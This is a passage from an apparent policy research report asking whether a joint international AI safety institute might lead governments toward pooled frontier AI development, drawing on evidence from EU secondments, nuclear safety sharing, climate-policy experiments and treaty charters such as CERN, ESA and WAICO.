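| Their country's state or administration | 33% | 72% |
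| Their national government | 13% | 45% |
| Their profession | 71% | 81% |

Secondees seem to add a new loyalty rather than replace the old one. Almost all felt loyal to their European Commission department, and nearly three-quarters still felt loyal to their home ministry. Former secondees were half as likely to feel loyal to the department, as one would expect if that loyalty came with the job. They were as likely as current secondees to feel loyal to the EU, but many may have felt that way before their secondment.

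Contacts also faded, with only 22 per cent of the former secondees dealing with Commission colleagues at least weekly. Several called this a "missed opportunity" for their employers. Their ministries had often lost interest in them while they were still at the Commission. One secondee sent a newsletter home and got little response from senior managers. Another found that his boss had visited his Commission department without stopping by his office.

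Most secondees (94 per cent of the current Dutch group and 74 per cent of the Nordic one) said that people in their position behaved as independent experts. Trondal and colleagues caution that respondents may have wanted to look good. One former Dutch secondee described himself as an independent expert but added that his Commission manager had used him to leak information to his Dutch employer.

Dutch and Nordic secondees may also have had more freedom than most. Some interviewees said the French government consulted its secondees directly and used them to pursue French interests. A Swedish government agency found that Britain coordinated its secondees through the Cabinet Office, while Sweden had no overall strategy for its own. The United States and China would be more likely to follow the French and British example at an AI safety institute, because each would have much more at stake there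 than Sweden had at the Commission.

A larger survey in early 2011 included secondees from the rest of the EU. It went to all 1,098 secondees then at the Commission, and about 400 replied, according to *The Autonomy of National officials in the European Commission* (Policy & Politics, 2015). *National officials working for the Commission display a surprising amount of independence* (Trondal, Murdoch and Geys, 2015) reports that secondees were more attached to the Commission than their incentives would suggest, especially if they felt that it treated them like permanent staff. But *Representative bureaucracy and seconded national government officials in the European Commission* (Murdoch, Trondal and Geys, 2016), which uses the same survey, found that secondees from countries that prefer to keep powers at the national level more often saw themselves as representing their government.

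### Separating change from self-selection

People who already favour international cooperation are more likely to apply to an international body, and the body may prefer to hire them. Their views then look like a result of the job even if the job has not changed them. Selection may matter less than one would expect among senior Commission officials. When Hooghe asked them why they had joined, only about a quarter mentioned European ideals, while 39 per cent mentioned building a career. Secondees may be more self-selected, since they have often dealt with the Commission before and asked to go to Brussels.

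Hooghe tried to separate selection from socialization by looking at length of service. Selection affects the views people arrive with, whereas socialization should change those views the longer they stay. This method can mislead if sceptics leave early, because the people still there after 20 years would then be more supportive than new arrivals even if none had changed their mind.

Following the same people over time, as Murdoch and colleagues did, removes that problem, but views can still change for reasons unrelated to the job. Europe's financial crisis fell between their two surveys and could have affected officials everywhere. Comparing departments that were reorganized with those that were not deals with this, because the crisis affected both.

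Nobody has used an equally strong design for secondees. Trondal and colleagues compared different people at different stages, and asked those who had returned to recall their posting. A ministry with more suitable applicants than places could choose among them by lottery, then question both those selected and those turned down before the posting, during it and a few years afterwards. Any lasting difference between the two groups would then be due to the posting.

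For now, the case for a lasting loyalty shift among secondees is weak. Permanent staff seem to change a little over many years. Secondees appear to learn a role that they mostly drop when they go home, and to gain knowledge and contacts that their ministries often fail to use. *'Supranationalism' in question* (Connolly and Kassim, 2016) notes that researchers still disagree about whether officials form their beliefs before or after joining, so stronger evidence could change this conclusion.

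### Sharing nuclear-weapon safety technology

Engineers from rival countries may learn to trust each other with particular information even if their loyalties don't change. *Keep your enemies safer* (Ding, 2024) examines when the United States helped other nuclear powers prevent accidental or unauthorized explosions. The technology included sensors that distinguish a missile's normal flight from a fall off a truck, and electronic locks that keep a weapon from working without a code.

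The American government shared these devices selectively, even though an accident anywhere could start a war. Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, thought that any country that acquired nuclear weapons should get help with the locks.

| Recipient | Period | Technology | American decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1961–1963 | Basic | Shared |
| China | 1990–1999 | Complex | Withheld |
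| Pakistan | 1998–2003 | Complex | Withheld |
| Russia | 1994–2007 | Complex | Shared |

Other scholars explain such decisions by what the giver stands to lose. Helping a new nuclear power may look like approval and encourage others to build weapons. A country with safer weapons might also keep them at higher readiness, a form of risk compensation.

Ding argues that the technology's complexity also matters. Engineers can explain the idea behind a simple lock in a conversation or a document. More complex safety devices depend on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn on the job and struggle to write down. They are also so closely tied to a weapon's design that explaining them could reveal secrets. Scientists on both sides can judge what to explain, and trust each other to stop there, only after working together regularly. On this account, the United States could share basic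 technology with the Soviet Union at the height of the Cold War, but needed an established working relationship to share complex technology with Russia.

Ding used interviews and archives to trace these decisions, but four cases cannot fully separate the effects of working relationships from those of politics. In the 1990s Russia was friendly to the United States and short of money, and those conditions could have produced both the scientific exchanges and the sharing of technology.

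China's case suggests that contact in a neighbouring field is not enough. Hecker (2026) recounts in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* that American and Chinese scientists began working together after the political opening of the early 1970s and soon cooperated on nuclear science, nuclear power and civil nuclear safety. But the United States still withheld complex weapon-safety technology from China in the 1990s.

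Strategic competition has since "derailed official engagement" at the nuclear security centre that the US and China opened near Beijing ten years ago, according to NTI (2026), a non-profit that works to reduce nuclear risks. In July 2026, NTI and two Chinese organizations used the centre for a Track II dialogue, in which experts talk without formally representing their governments.

Ding's argument implies that governments could exchange simple AI test methods without much preparation. Methods for securing model weights, or for examining a company's most advanced model without exposing how it was built, would probably require years of regular work between the same engineers, which a joint safety institute could provide. In the Russian case, however, rivals shared safety measures for weapons that each continued to develop separately. The case suggests that safety cooperation can deepen, but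 gives no reason to expect it to lead to joint development.

### Postings at a joint AI safety institute

Some national AI safety institutes have planned staff exchanges, and a joint institute would probably rely on secondees at first because it could recruit them quickly. A four-year limit like the Commission's would leave little time for their views to change. At Hooghe's average rate, four years of service would add about 0.06 points of support on her seven-point scale, and even at the rate for people who joined young, it would add only 0.3.

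Longer contracts would help, but they create a dilemma for supporters of the stepping-stone hypothesis. Permanent staff are the most likely to become committed to joint work, but they no longer work in the ministries that would decide on pooled development. Secondees return to those ministries, usually with their national loyalties unchanged. A mixture may work best, with permanent staff preserving the institute's methods and secondees taking those methods back to their ministries.

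Who pays secondees seems to affect their loyalties less than their daily work does, since the Commission's secondees formed strong ties to their departments there while their governments paid them. The source of pay would matter more at an AI institute that borrowed researchers from companies, because a researcher on one company's payroll should not be testing a rival's unreleased model. The institute would need to pay such researchers itself or keep them away from that work.

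A guaranteed job at home would encourage cautious officials to apply, including some who were sceptical of cooperation. If these sceptics changed their minds, their views would carry more weight with colleagues. The guarantee would also remind officials that their home government controls their careers. It would be more useful if it specified a post in AI policy, where a returning official who knew how the institute tested models could advise ministers on what to do next. Several of the Dutch secondees returned to managers who showed little interest in what they had learned.

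Security clearance could undo much of this. Governments vet their own citizens partly for foreign ties that might compromise them, so they would tend to clear the officials whose national loyalty they doubted least for work at an AI institute. Once there, these officials might have to report friendships with colleagues from a rival state and stay out of rooms where others handled model weights. Secondees felt most attached to the Commission when it treated them like everyone else, which an institute could not do if access depended on nationality.

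Clearance rules can restrict contact even between close allies. One former Dutch secondee said his ministry told its staff to avoid him when they visited Brussels, in case he passed on classified information from the Commission. An institute could reduce the problem by keeping most of its work unclassified and using openly released models, so that all its researchers could work together. They would then get to know each other well but gain little practice handling the secrets a shared frontier laboratory would have to protect.

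## Experiments on whether mild measures weaken support for strong ones

The argument that a joint safety institute could satisfy public demand for action on AI depends on a psychological claim. Researchers have tested similar claims in climate policy experiments, where the strong measure is often a carbon tax, a charge on each ton of carbon dioxide emitted.

### A green nudge and a carbon tax

A nudge steers people's choices without forbidding anything or costing them much. In six experiments published in 2019, American behavioural scientists tested whether offering a nudge would weaken support for a carbon tax. The nudge would put households on a renewable electricity plan unless they opted out, and the tax would be $40 a ton.

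In the first experiment, 201 people imagined that they were policymakers. Half could introduce the tax or do nothing, and 70 per cent of them chose the tax. The other half could introduce the tax, the nudge, both or neither, and only 55 per cent of them chose the tax, either alone or with the nudge.

Later experiments varied the participants, the policies and the order of the choices. In the table, "without the nudge" means people either could not choose the nudge or decided on the tax first.

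| Participants | Nudge | Tax | Support for tax without the nudge | Support for tax with the nudge | Significant at the 5% level? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 201 online | Green energy | Carbon | 70% | 55% | Yes |
| 401 online | Green energy | Carbon | 72% | 63% | No |
| 399 online, warned of higher prices | Green energy | Carbon | 46% | 38% | No |
| 402 online, warned of higher prices | Green energy | Carbon | 45% | 26% | Yes |
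| 400 online, warned of higher prices | Retirement saving | Carbon | 44% | 44% | No |
| 409 online | Green energy | Carbon | 61% | 43% | Yes |
| 401 online | Retirement saving | Social security | 59% | 41% | Yes |
| 321 policy school alumni | Green energy | Carbon | 76% | 59% | Yes |
| 320 policy school alumni | Retirement saving | Social security | 64% | 54% | No |
| 379 online | Green energy | Carbon | 70% | 60% | No |

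The retirement nudge did not change support for the carbon tax, so people were not simply reluctant to pass two policies at once. Support for the tax fell only when the nudge dealt with the same problem. Deciding on the tax first did not reduce support for that nudge.

Expertise did little to stop the offer of a nudge from reducing support for the taxes. More than half of the policy school alumni had worked in jobs that influenced public policy, and support also fell among this group. Participants generally thought the nudge was at least as effective as the tax, although a tax would cut emissions far more. Even those who knew this were less likely to choose the tax when the nudge was also available.

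The last experiment tested two remedies. Some participants learned that the nudge would have only a small effect because most emissions came from other sources, and 72 per cent of them supported the tax, compared with 60 per cent of those who heard about the nudge without this information. Telling people that the government could use the revenue to lower other taxes raised support to 73 per cent. Neither remedy significantly changed support for the nudge.

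Governments could therefore found a joint safety institute without losing support for stronger measures if they were frank about its limits, for example by explaining that it would test models but could not stop a company from releasing one. The ministers announcing it would have little reason to emphasize this, since they would want credit for dealing with the problem.

Announcing both measures together might not stop the mild one from weakening support for the strong one. When participants considered the nudge and the carbon tax at the same time, 45 per cent supported the tax, about the same as when they decided on the nudge first. A single package may work better than separate options because people cannot pick only the easy part. *Effects of policy design complexity on public support for climate policy*, a study of 9,115 people in the United States and Germany, found that combining popular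 and unpopular measures could increase support.

### When people think enough has been done

Japan ran a national campaign to save electricity after the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident. About four years later, Seth Werfel, a graduate student at Stanford, used the campaign to test whether people who remembered their own efforts would want less from the government. Kubota (2017) reports in *Emphasizing individual solutions to big issues can reduce support for government efforts* that Werfel surveyed about 12,000 people in Japan. Half of them ticked off the energy-saving actions they had taken. The rest either read about the campaign without a checklist or received no information about it, according to Scientific American's *Small Steps to Save Energy Exhaust Political Will for Bigger Actions*.

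People who completed the checklist were about 13 per cent less likely to support a higher carbon tax. Werfel then sent the checklist to about 200 people who had not received it the first time. Opposition to government action grew most among those who ticked the most boxes, but people who save a lot of energy may differ from others in ways that also affect their politics. A checklist with one very easy action had no effect. Similarly, the modest Asia-Pacific Partnership did little to displace Kyoto.

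Werfel's participants were thinking about their own efforts, whereas an AI institute would act on the public's behalf. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) studied a closer case, companies' voluntary environmental programmes, in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* In separate experiments, they described such programmes to voters, environmental activists and government officials, and recorded how much regulation each group then wanted. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less likely to seek strict government rules. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part.

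If the same is true of AI, an institute with access to every leading developer's models would reduce demand for binding rules more than one that worked with only a few developers. But broad access would also help the institute find dangers, so limiting that access to protect support for binding rules would make the institute less useful.

The results from Malhotra and colleagues' sample of officials and from the policy school alumni make it harder to dismiss crowding-out as a mistake of inattentive voters. But all these experiments measured stated preferences with nothing at stake, whereas governments deciding on a treaty also hear from companies, allies and their own experts. A 15-point fall in public support could defeat a proposal that depended on a close referendum but make no difference to one that a president wanted for military reasons.

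### Experiments that found little or no crowding-out

Other researchers have tested the idea behind Werfel's study, with mixed results. Landcare Research's *Crowding out* describes an experiment with 1,846 owners of small rural properties in New Zealand. Those who read about the importance of saving energy and reducing waste were less supportive of climate policy for farming. But *Moderating spillover* reports that thinking about one's own green behaviour rarely reduces support for climate policy and can increase it. Support fell only when the policy seemed to put costs on individuals rather than industry.

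A safety institute might do little to weaken public support for a limit on frontier training, because companies would bear most of the limit's direct cost. Support for pooled development is more vulnerable because taxpayers would pay for a shared frontier laboratory.

The largest body of contrary evidence comes from studies of solar geoengineering, which would cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight, for example with particles sprayed into the upper atmosphere. Critics fear that people who hear about it will see less need to cut emissions. In April 2024, researchers tested this with 2,509 Americans, who read about geoengineering, emissions cuts, both or neither, and then rated eight climate policies, including a carbon tax and an international treaty.

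Reading about geoengineering did not significantly change average support for these policies. Readers had absorbed the information, since about 70 per cent of them knew that some experts considered the method promising, compared with 20 per cent of the other participants. On average, reading about it made people more worried about global warming and less confident that technology could solve the problem without emission cuts. Support for cutting emissions rose slightly among people who initially had little concern about the climate.

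Tests of actual behaviour give similar results. *Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect* describes an experiment with about 340,000 Facebook users, in which mentioning geoengineering generally did not change people's willingness to support an environmental charity. The exceptions involved extreme messengers or wording. An earlier American experiment similarly found that a very optimistic description of geoengineering could reduce support for emission cuts, while a more moderate one did not.

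Geoengineering and green nudges may have different effects because they imply different things about climate change. A new default electricity plan suggests that the problem is easy to manage, while a proposal to dim the sun suggests that experts are alarmed. An AI safety institute could give either impression, depending on whether people heard more about its founding or about alarming test results. The experiments also differed in design, since participants could choose the nudge as a policy, whereas most people in the geoengineering studies only read about geoengineering as a possibility.

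### Early measures that build support

Research on policy sequencing examines how early measures can make stricter ones easier to adopt later. *Sequencing to Ratchet Up Climate Policy Stringency* (Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues, 2018) develops a model of this process using examples from Germany and California. In the model, a government facing an obstacle to a strict policy first adopts a weaker one that removes or reduces the obstacle, and a later government can then go further.

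They had set out four kinds of obstacle in an earlier version, *What Stands in the Way Becomes the Way* (2017):

- The policy costs too much, often because clean technology is still expensive.
- Powerful groups would lose from it, and few would gain.
- The government lacks trusted institutions that could carry it out.
- Other countries or states would take advantage by keeping their own rules weak.

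Germany and California supported renewable energy early, which created businesses and other groups that lobbied for stronger climate policy. California also set up the Air Resources Board in the 1960s to manage air quality. The board's experience and reputation later helped the state introduce emissions trading, according to the Potsdam Institute's *Overcoming barriers for climate policy*.

Like the Air Resources Board, a joint AI safety institute could give governments experts they trust to check compliance with a binding agreement. It is harder to see how an institute would create a lobby for pooled development. Companies that sell model-testing services would profit from compulsory testing, but not necessarily from a shared government laboratory. Starting with an institute may therefore help advocates of binding rules more than advocates of pooling.

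Pahle and colleagues do not think that one measure automatically leads to the next. A weak early policy may block a better one by diverting governments from it or by creating interests that defend the weak policy. They chose Germany and California partly because these were among the most advanced places in climate policy, and such cases cannot show how often a first step leads nowhere. In *Modelling the impacts of policy sequencing on energy decarbonization*, a more recent study of American climate policy, Luo, Peng and colleagues write that little is known about how starting with subsidies affects later policies.

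Montfort, Fesenfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Policy sequencing can increase public support for ambitious climate policy*, looked for this effect among voters by surveying 1,511 people in Switzerland around a referendum on a stricter climate law in June 2021. Respondents rated packages of measures with different carbon taxes, and said whether earlier policies that rewarded climate-friendly behaviour had influenced them. Those who said yes were more supportive of high carbon taxes. Montfort and colleagues caution that this is a correlation, since people who already cared about the climate may have been more likely to notice the earlier policies.

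Swiss voters rejected the stricter law, with 51.6 per cent against, despite years of earlier rewards. The government then returned to subsidies, and 59.1 per cent of voters approved a new law in June 2023.

Past success went with more support for a carbon tax in Switzerland and less in Japan. One explanation is that the Swiss policies made a carbon tax cheaper to live with. A driver who used a tax reduction to buy an electric car pays little extra when petrol prices rise. In Japan, Werfel's checklist gave people a feeling of progress without making a carbon tax cheaper for them. By the same reasoning, a safety institute would be more likely to build support for binding rules if its research made them cheaper to follow.

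### How to test the question for AI

There seems to be no published experiment on whether voluntary commitments, testing institutes or international statements change support for binding rules on AI, though surveys have come close to this question. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports an experiment in seven countries on how people want governments to regulate AI and who should do it. Brazilians slightly favoured self-regulation by technology companies, while people in India and South Africa had no clear preference. Respondents who saw AI as very risky supported regulation more, but trust in technology companies made no significant difference.

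*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) found that people who trusted AI companies were less supportive of strong regulation, but the link was no longer significant after controlling for how risky they thought AI was. If perceived risk is what matters, an institute would weaken support for strict rules mainly by making AI seem safer. People who trusted their government wanted more regulation, both mild and strong, so a government institute that earned public trust might increase support. But these are correlations, and *Governing Artificial Intelligence* found no link with trust in government.

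An experiment in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) offers a possible template. Members of the public and AI researchers imagined working for a company whose largest AI model had feelings. Some learned that there were safeguards against the model suffering, some learned that there were none, and some learned nothing about safeguards. They then said whether they supported the project. To test whether mild measures weaken support for strong ones, researchers could keep this design but ask about binding rules and pooled development.

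| What each group reads | What comparing the groups would show |
|---|---|
| Nothing about AI safety measures | The normal level of support |
| AI companies have made voluntary safety commitments | Whether company promises reduce support |
| Governments have signed a statement on AI risks | Whether words alone reduce it |
| Governments have founded a joint safety institute | Whether an institute reduces it |
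| The same, but the institute cannot stop a dangerous release | Whether frankness restores support |
| The same, but the institute has found a dangerous model | Whether bad news increases support |
| Governments have founded a joint earthquake institute | Whether any new institute has the same effect |

Everyone would then rate a binding limit on frontier training and a shared frontier laboratory, in random order. Separate ratings matter because an institute could weaken support for one measure and strengthen support for the other. Participants would also say how dangerous they thought AI was and whether governments had done enough, which would help explain any change. If half the first group supported a measure, the researchers would need about 1,600 people in each group, or 11,000 in all, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a five-point fall. The researchers should repeat the questions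 some weeks later, because a brief effect would matter little to a government.

The descriptions should be realistic. For the group reading about company promises, researchers could draw on *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), which scores 16 companies on how far their public actions matched their commitments. Some participants could see only the promises, and others could also see the companies' record of keeping them.

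The most useful participants would be legislators and officials who work on AI, since they would advise on any agreement or vote on it. Too few would take part to fill seven groups, so researchers could use only two of the descriptions, the joint safety institute and the earthquake institute. Researchers could ask the officials how much money and staff time they would give to preparing talks on a shared laboratory. This is closer to a decision officials make than a general question about support.

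## Founding charters and later expansion

A joint safety institute's founding treaty might not allow it to start building frontier models, even if voters and officials wanted it to. Governments can expand a joint body by giving it new work within its existing purposes or by changing its treaty, which usually takes much wider agreement.

| Body | To start new work within its purposes | To change its treaty |
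|---|---|---|
| CERN | Two-thirds of all members | Every member must accept |
| ESA | A majority of all members, for an optional programme | Every member must accept |
| European Union | Where the treaties provide no specific power, all governments and the European Parliament | Every member must ratify |
| International Atomic Energy Agency | Usually a majority of its board | Two-thirds of those voting at its conference, then acceptance by two-thirds of all members |

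### CERN's narrow purpose

CERN's founders confined it to research "of a pure scientific and fundamental character". Article II of the *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) bars it from any involvement in military work and requires it to publish its results or otherwise make them available. Members have never loosened these limits, which are worded the same in the original text, published in Britain's treaty series (FCDO (1960)), and in the version amended in 1971.

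CERN has nevertheless grown enormously, because each larger accelerator served the same purpose. Its members had to amend the convention to build a new machine only once, and the reason was the machine's location. In the 1960s, physicists wanted an accelerator about ten times as powerful as CERN's largest. According to a paper for the Belgian Chamber of Representatives, it could not be built beside the existing one because the ground was unstable and the site had to cover 20 square kilometres, and the original convention provided for a single laboratory at Geneva. The members could have founded a second organization, but they amended the convention instead, which let them keep one council, one scientific committee and one finance committee.

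CERN's Council recommended the amendments in December 1967, and they came into force in January 1971, once every member had accepted them in writing. By then, engineers had found a way to build the new accelerator underground next to the old site after all, and it started up in 1976.

The amended convention also has detailed rules for members that want to join different programmes. Two-thirds of all members can approve a new programme, and each member then declares in writing which programmes it will join. Members pay only for those programmes and generally cannot vote on the others. The Council can set a minimum period of participation and a spending limit. A country that joins a programme late must contribute to what the others have already spent on equipment. These rules were useful because Britain had refused in 1968 to help pay for the new accelerator and changed its mind only in late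 1970.

A joint AI safety institute that copied CERN's purposes could grow very large without coming any closer to pooled development. CERN's duty to publish would be as much of a barrier as its restriction to fundamental research, since no government would pay billions of dollars for a frontier model and then let everyone copy it. CERN's members may also withhold any information if they think releasing it would harm their security. With the same clause in an AI charter, a government could lawfully refuse to let the institute examine its companies' best models.

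### Optional programmes

ESA's founders made it much easier to add new kinds of work. Article V of the ESA Convention (United Nations, 1983) requires every member to take part in activities such as education, technological research and scientific satellites, and makes others optional. According to *Annex III*, a copy of the rules posted by Japan's space agency (JAXA), a member has three months to declare that it is not interested in an optional programme. The remaining states then set out the terms in a declaration.

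CERN's members have to opt in to a programme, whereas ESA's have to opt out. An official who wants to keep their country out of an ESA programme must therefore persuade a minister to say no in public. This probably matters little for expensive programmes, because governments still decide how much to pledge.

Members have used this article more than any other to expand ESA. It covered the Ariane launcher and Spacelab, and most of the agency's money now goes to optional programmes. Members can also add money to these programmes later. At the 2025 ministerial meeting, some states did so for programmes that were already under way and outside the package under negotiation (ESA, 2025). They also funded European Resilience from Space, an optional programme for satellite services with both civilian and military users. ESA's purposes are "exclusively peaceful", but its members now take that phrase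 to allow non-aggressive defence work, and they moved the agency into this sensitive new field without amending its treaty.

Eumetsat, the European weather-satellite organization, started with a stricter charter and had to loosen it. Its original convention required all members to agree to any new programme, which made it hard to start one that every member could accept but only some wanted to pay for. In 1991 the members agreed to allow optional programmes while keeping the main weather satellites compulsory, but it took until 2000 for enough of them to ratify the change. A safety institute that planned to add optional programmes later could face a similar wait, during which companies would release many generations of models.

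### Powers for existing aims

The 1957 treaty establishing the European Economic Community allowed for needs its founders could not foresee. Article 235, now Article 352 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, lets member governments act when the treaty sets an aim but grants no power to achieve it. The governments must agree unanimously on a proposal from the Commission, and since 2009 the European Parliament must also consent.

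Governments made little use of the article until October 1972, when their leaders agreed to apply it widely. They then used it to set up a regional development fund and pass early environmental laws, including a 1979 directive protecting wild birds. In 1987 a treaty amendment gave the Community explicit powers over the environment, confirming an expansion that had begun more than a decade earlier. This is the clearest legal example of a limited step leading to a larger one.

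The European Court of Justice ruled in 1996 that the Community could not use the article to join the European Convention on Human Rights, because a change that fundamental required a treaty amendment. A similar court would probably object if an AI institute whose sole aim was safety research used such a clause to build models for its members' ministries. Training an experimental model to study how it fails would be easier to defend.

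Euratom is a good reason not to expect too much from such clauses. Article 203 of its treaty is almost identical to Article 235 of the EEC Treaty, but Euratom shrank while the common market grew.

The IAEA grew through a clause in its statute that allows it to inspect nuclear activities when states ask it to. Few states asked when the agency started work in 1957, but the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty required states without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA inspection of all their nuclear material. This separate treaty turned an optional service into a worldwide inspection system without a change to the IAEA's statute. Changing the statute would have been difficult. Members approved an enlargement of the agency's board in 1999, but 25 years later too few had accepted it for it to take effect.

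Another of the IAEA's original powers went unused for much longer. Its founders expected the agency to store nuclear material and supply it to members, but the IAEA did not receive uranium for its own fuel reserve until 2019, at a site in Kazakhstan.

An AI charter could follow the inspection clause by letting the institute test any model at a government's request. If governments later agreed that testing should be compulsory, they would have an institute ready to do it. This would be build-up in Schmitter's terms and would not bring a shared laboratory any closer.

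### Fixed terms and planned renegotiation

ITER's members made expansion difficult by giving the project an end date. Their agreement came into force in October 2007 and runs for 35 years, with the last five set aside for shutting down the reactor. The members can extend it by up to ten years if they all agree, but an extension cannot change the nature of ITER's work, for example by turning the project into a joint builder of power stations.

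The members have not yet extended the term, though they will probably need to. First plasma is now due in 2033 or 2034 and the shutdown period starts in 2037, so the current term leaves only three or four years for experiments. A fixed term forces members to review a project, but by then they may be deciding only whether to finish it.

Intelsat, the international communications satellite network, is the best example of governments using a deadline to change who controlled a joint project. In 1964 only the United States could build and launch the satellites. Under the interim agreement of that year, Comsat, a private American company, held 61 per cent of the investment and votes and managed the system. European governments disliked this but did not want to be left out, so they insisted on a temporary arrangement. The agreement called for a report on permanent arrangements by January 1969,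 with the aim of having them in force a year later.

Negotiators met in Washington in February 1969 and argued for more than two years. The permanent agreement took effect in February 1973, three years late. It made Intelsat an international organization in its own right, with an assembly in which each state had one vote. On its board, no member could cast more than 40 per cent of the votes, however much it had invested. Intelsat's own staff took over management from Comsat by the end of the decade.

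Intelsat's members ran satellites from the start, so they did not move from research to development. But the interim agreement shows how a leading country and its weaker partners can begin work before they agree on control. The leader gets its way at first, and the others get a set date to seek better terms. Intelsat's weaker members had some leverage by 1969 because a global network needed ground stations in their territory. To have similar leverage, the smaller members of a joint AI project would need something the leader could not easily replace, such as chipmaking equipment or large amounts of electricity.

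### The World AI Cooperation Organization

The newest treaty in this field is the agreement to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China proposed and will host in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries signed it on 16 July 2026, including Russia, Brazil, South Africa, Kenya and Serbia. Seven more, including Iran and Vietnam, signed on 31 July (Fudan University, 2026). China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November, Xinhua reported. Three days later, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that WAICO had 38 founding members and that China had been the first to ratify (Yicai, 2026).

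The WAICO agreement enters into force after three ratifications, so Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, worries that the organization could begin with only three members. Two members would form a quorum, and he points out that one of them could then pass a decision alone, but only if the other abstained.

WAICO has broad purposes, which Magliveras lists as developing AI that is available to all, expanding cooperation, narrowing the gap in access between countries, and dealing with AI's risks. Its work must be civilian, and its functions include matching countries that need AI services with those that supply them, training people, aligning technical standards and encouraging open-source software. It is neither a joint safety institute nor a pooled development project, because it has no stated task of testing frontier models and its members have not agreed to share computing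 power or build a model.

WAICO's members could probably steer it toward either safety or development without a new treaty, because its purposes cover both and its Council of all members can set up subsidiary bodies. The Council decides by consensus if possible and otherwise by two-thirds of the members present and voting. If all 38 founders ratified and the minimum of 26 attended and voted, 18 could carry a decision, even if China voted against it. WAICO can also accept money from companies and other outsiders with the Council's approval, and earn revenue from joint projects.

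Such broad powers matter little unless members want to use them. China is the only named signatory with companies near the AI frontier, so a shared model would depend mainly on Chinese technology and money. China's government has described a modest programme. According to Xinhua, WAICO's priorities are to help developing countries build AI capacity, promote practical cooperation between industries, and support the United Nations. Joint research appears only as one of several ways to build capacity.

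Magliveras thinks WAICO might eventually produce binding rules on AI. Kendra Schaefer, a China technology analyst at the consultancy Trivium, sees WAICO as a counterweight to Western-led bodies and a way to encourage developing countries to adopt Chinese AI. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments, she adds that China's earlier attempts to found technology organizations have not been particularly successful.

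Other recent designs specify more clearly what the body may do. The UN General Assembly's terms of reference for its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, adopted in August 2025, limit the panel to assessing existing research and bar it from telling governments what to do. The Assembly could widen that mandate with another resolution, which no state would have to ratify. At the other extreme, Hausenloy and colleagues propose a treaty that would authorize MAGIC to train frontier models from the start and forbid such training elsewhere. States would then face the hardest decision before joining instead of years afterwards.

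### Two charters for a safety institute

Suppose twelve countries want to found a joint safety institute and are choosing between two invented charters.

| | Closed charter | Open charter |
|---|---|---|
| Core work | Testing models and researching safety, with every member paying | The same |
| Training frontier models | Forbidden | Allowed as an optional programme |
| Agreement needed to start training | All twelve members must amend the treaty and ratify the change | Nine of the twelve members |
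| Safety condition | None, because training is forbidden | Independent experts must confirm that the institute can test for the dangers the model is likely to pose |
| Security condition | Protection for borrowed models only | Inspectors must confirm that the site can protect a model's weights from theft by a hostile state |
| Who pays for the model and may use it | Not covered | Only members that join the programme |

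In the institute's fifth year, nine of its twelve members propose training a frontier model that their ministries and industries would share. They expect the training run to cost $6.6 billion, the figure that Abecassis and colleagues projected for 2028. Two members are undecided, and one, home to a leading AI company, opposes the plan.

The proposal fails at once under the closed charter. The nine supporters could try to win the opponent's consent, perhaps by promising its company the contract to build the model. The undecided members would then ask for something too, as Italy and Belgium did when ELDO tried to cut costs. Even if everyone agreed, twelve parliaments would have to ratify the change, and CERN's members took three years to ratify theirs.

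The nine might instead found a separate laboratory, which Schmitter calls spill-around. The institute would still have helped them, because they would know one another and could recruit from its staff. But they would need a new treaty, site and budget, and the opponent could argue that the world already had an international AI institute.

They might also look for a way around the ban. If the charter defined a frontier model by the number of operations used in training, the institute could eventually build a very capable model below the limit, because developers keep finding ways to do more with less computing power. A definition that compared each model with the best ones available would not become outdated, but members could keep disputing the comparison.

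Under the open charter, nine votes are just enough, and the proposal goes to the experts and inspectors. Suppose the experts approve it but the inspectors find that the site could not keep out a determined foreign intelligence service. Rebuilding the site takes a year, and the supporters have to decide whether their design is still worth training. The conditions work as the founders intended, but the institute falls behind private companies.

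If nine members split the cost equally, each pays about $730 million. If two governments vote for the programme but then decide not to join, the other seven must each pay about $940 million, which may persuade another to leave. CERN's minimum period of participation and spending limit would help, as long as members committed before the first one dropped out.

Under a supermajority rule, a state that opposes the project can no longer veto it, but it can still tell its company to stop lending models to the institute, or leave the institute altogether. The other members would then have a shared frontier project and a weaker safety programme. France did something similar at Euratom when it refused inspections that the treaty required. A supermajority rule therefore works best when the institute does not depend on the states most likely to lose the vote.

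### Which states would sign?

The opponent might expect all this and refuse to join under the open charter. The institute might create a competitor for the opponent's companies, and secrets that institute staff learned during testing might end up in a rival model. Governments that merely dislike open-ended commitments may hesitate too. CERN's narrow purpose helped its supporters get it through the French parliament in 1954. WAICO's promoters seem to have had the same concern. Xinhua reported that membership would not impose unnecessary limits on a country's AI development or affect its cooperation with others.

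A closed charter also attracts fewer members. Countries without frontier companies may care more about getting access to good models than about testing other people's. WAICO has attracted many such countries by promising access and training. An open charter might therefore suit a group of middle powers, while a closed one might suit an institute that includes both the United States and China.

The effect on pooled development depends on how many states the open charter would deter. Let *f* be the chance that governments set up the institute. If *p₁* and *p₀* are again the chances of pooling with and without it, the overall chance of pooling is *f p₁* + (1 − *f*) *p₀*. The inputs in the following example are all made up, and *p₀* is 3 per cent.

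| | Chance of founding the institute | Chance of pooling if founded | Overall chance of pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed charter | 80% | 5% | 4.6% |
| Open charter | 40% | 15% | 7.8% |

On these figures, someone who only wanted pooled development should prefer the open charter unless it cut the chance of founding the institute to below about 13 per cent. Someone who mainly wanted safety research should prefer the closed charter, because it is twice as likely to produce an institute. If the opponent could also use the closed institute to block a separate laboratory, the institute's 5 per cent chance of leading to pooled development might fall to 2 per cent. That is below *p₀*, so the institute would be a substitute for pooled development rather than a weak stepping stone to it.

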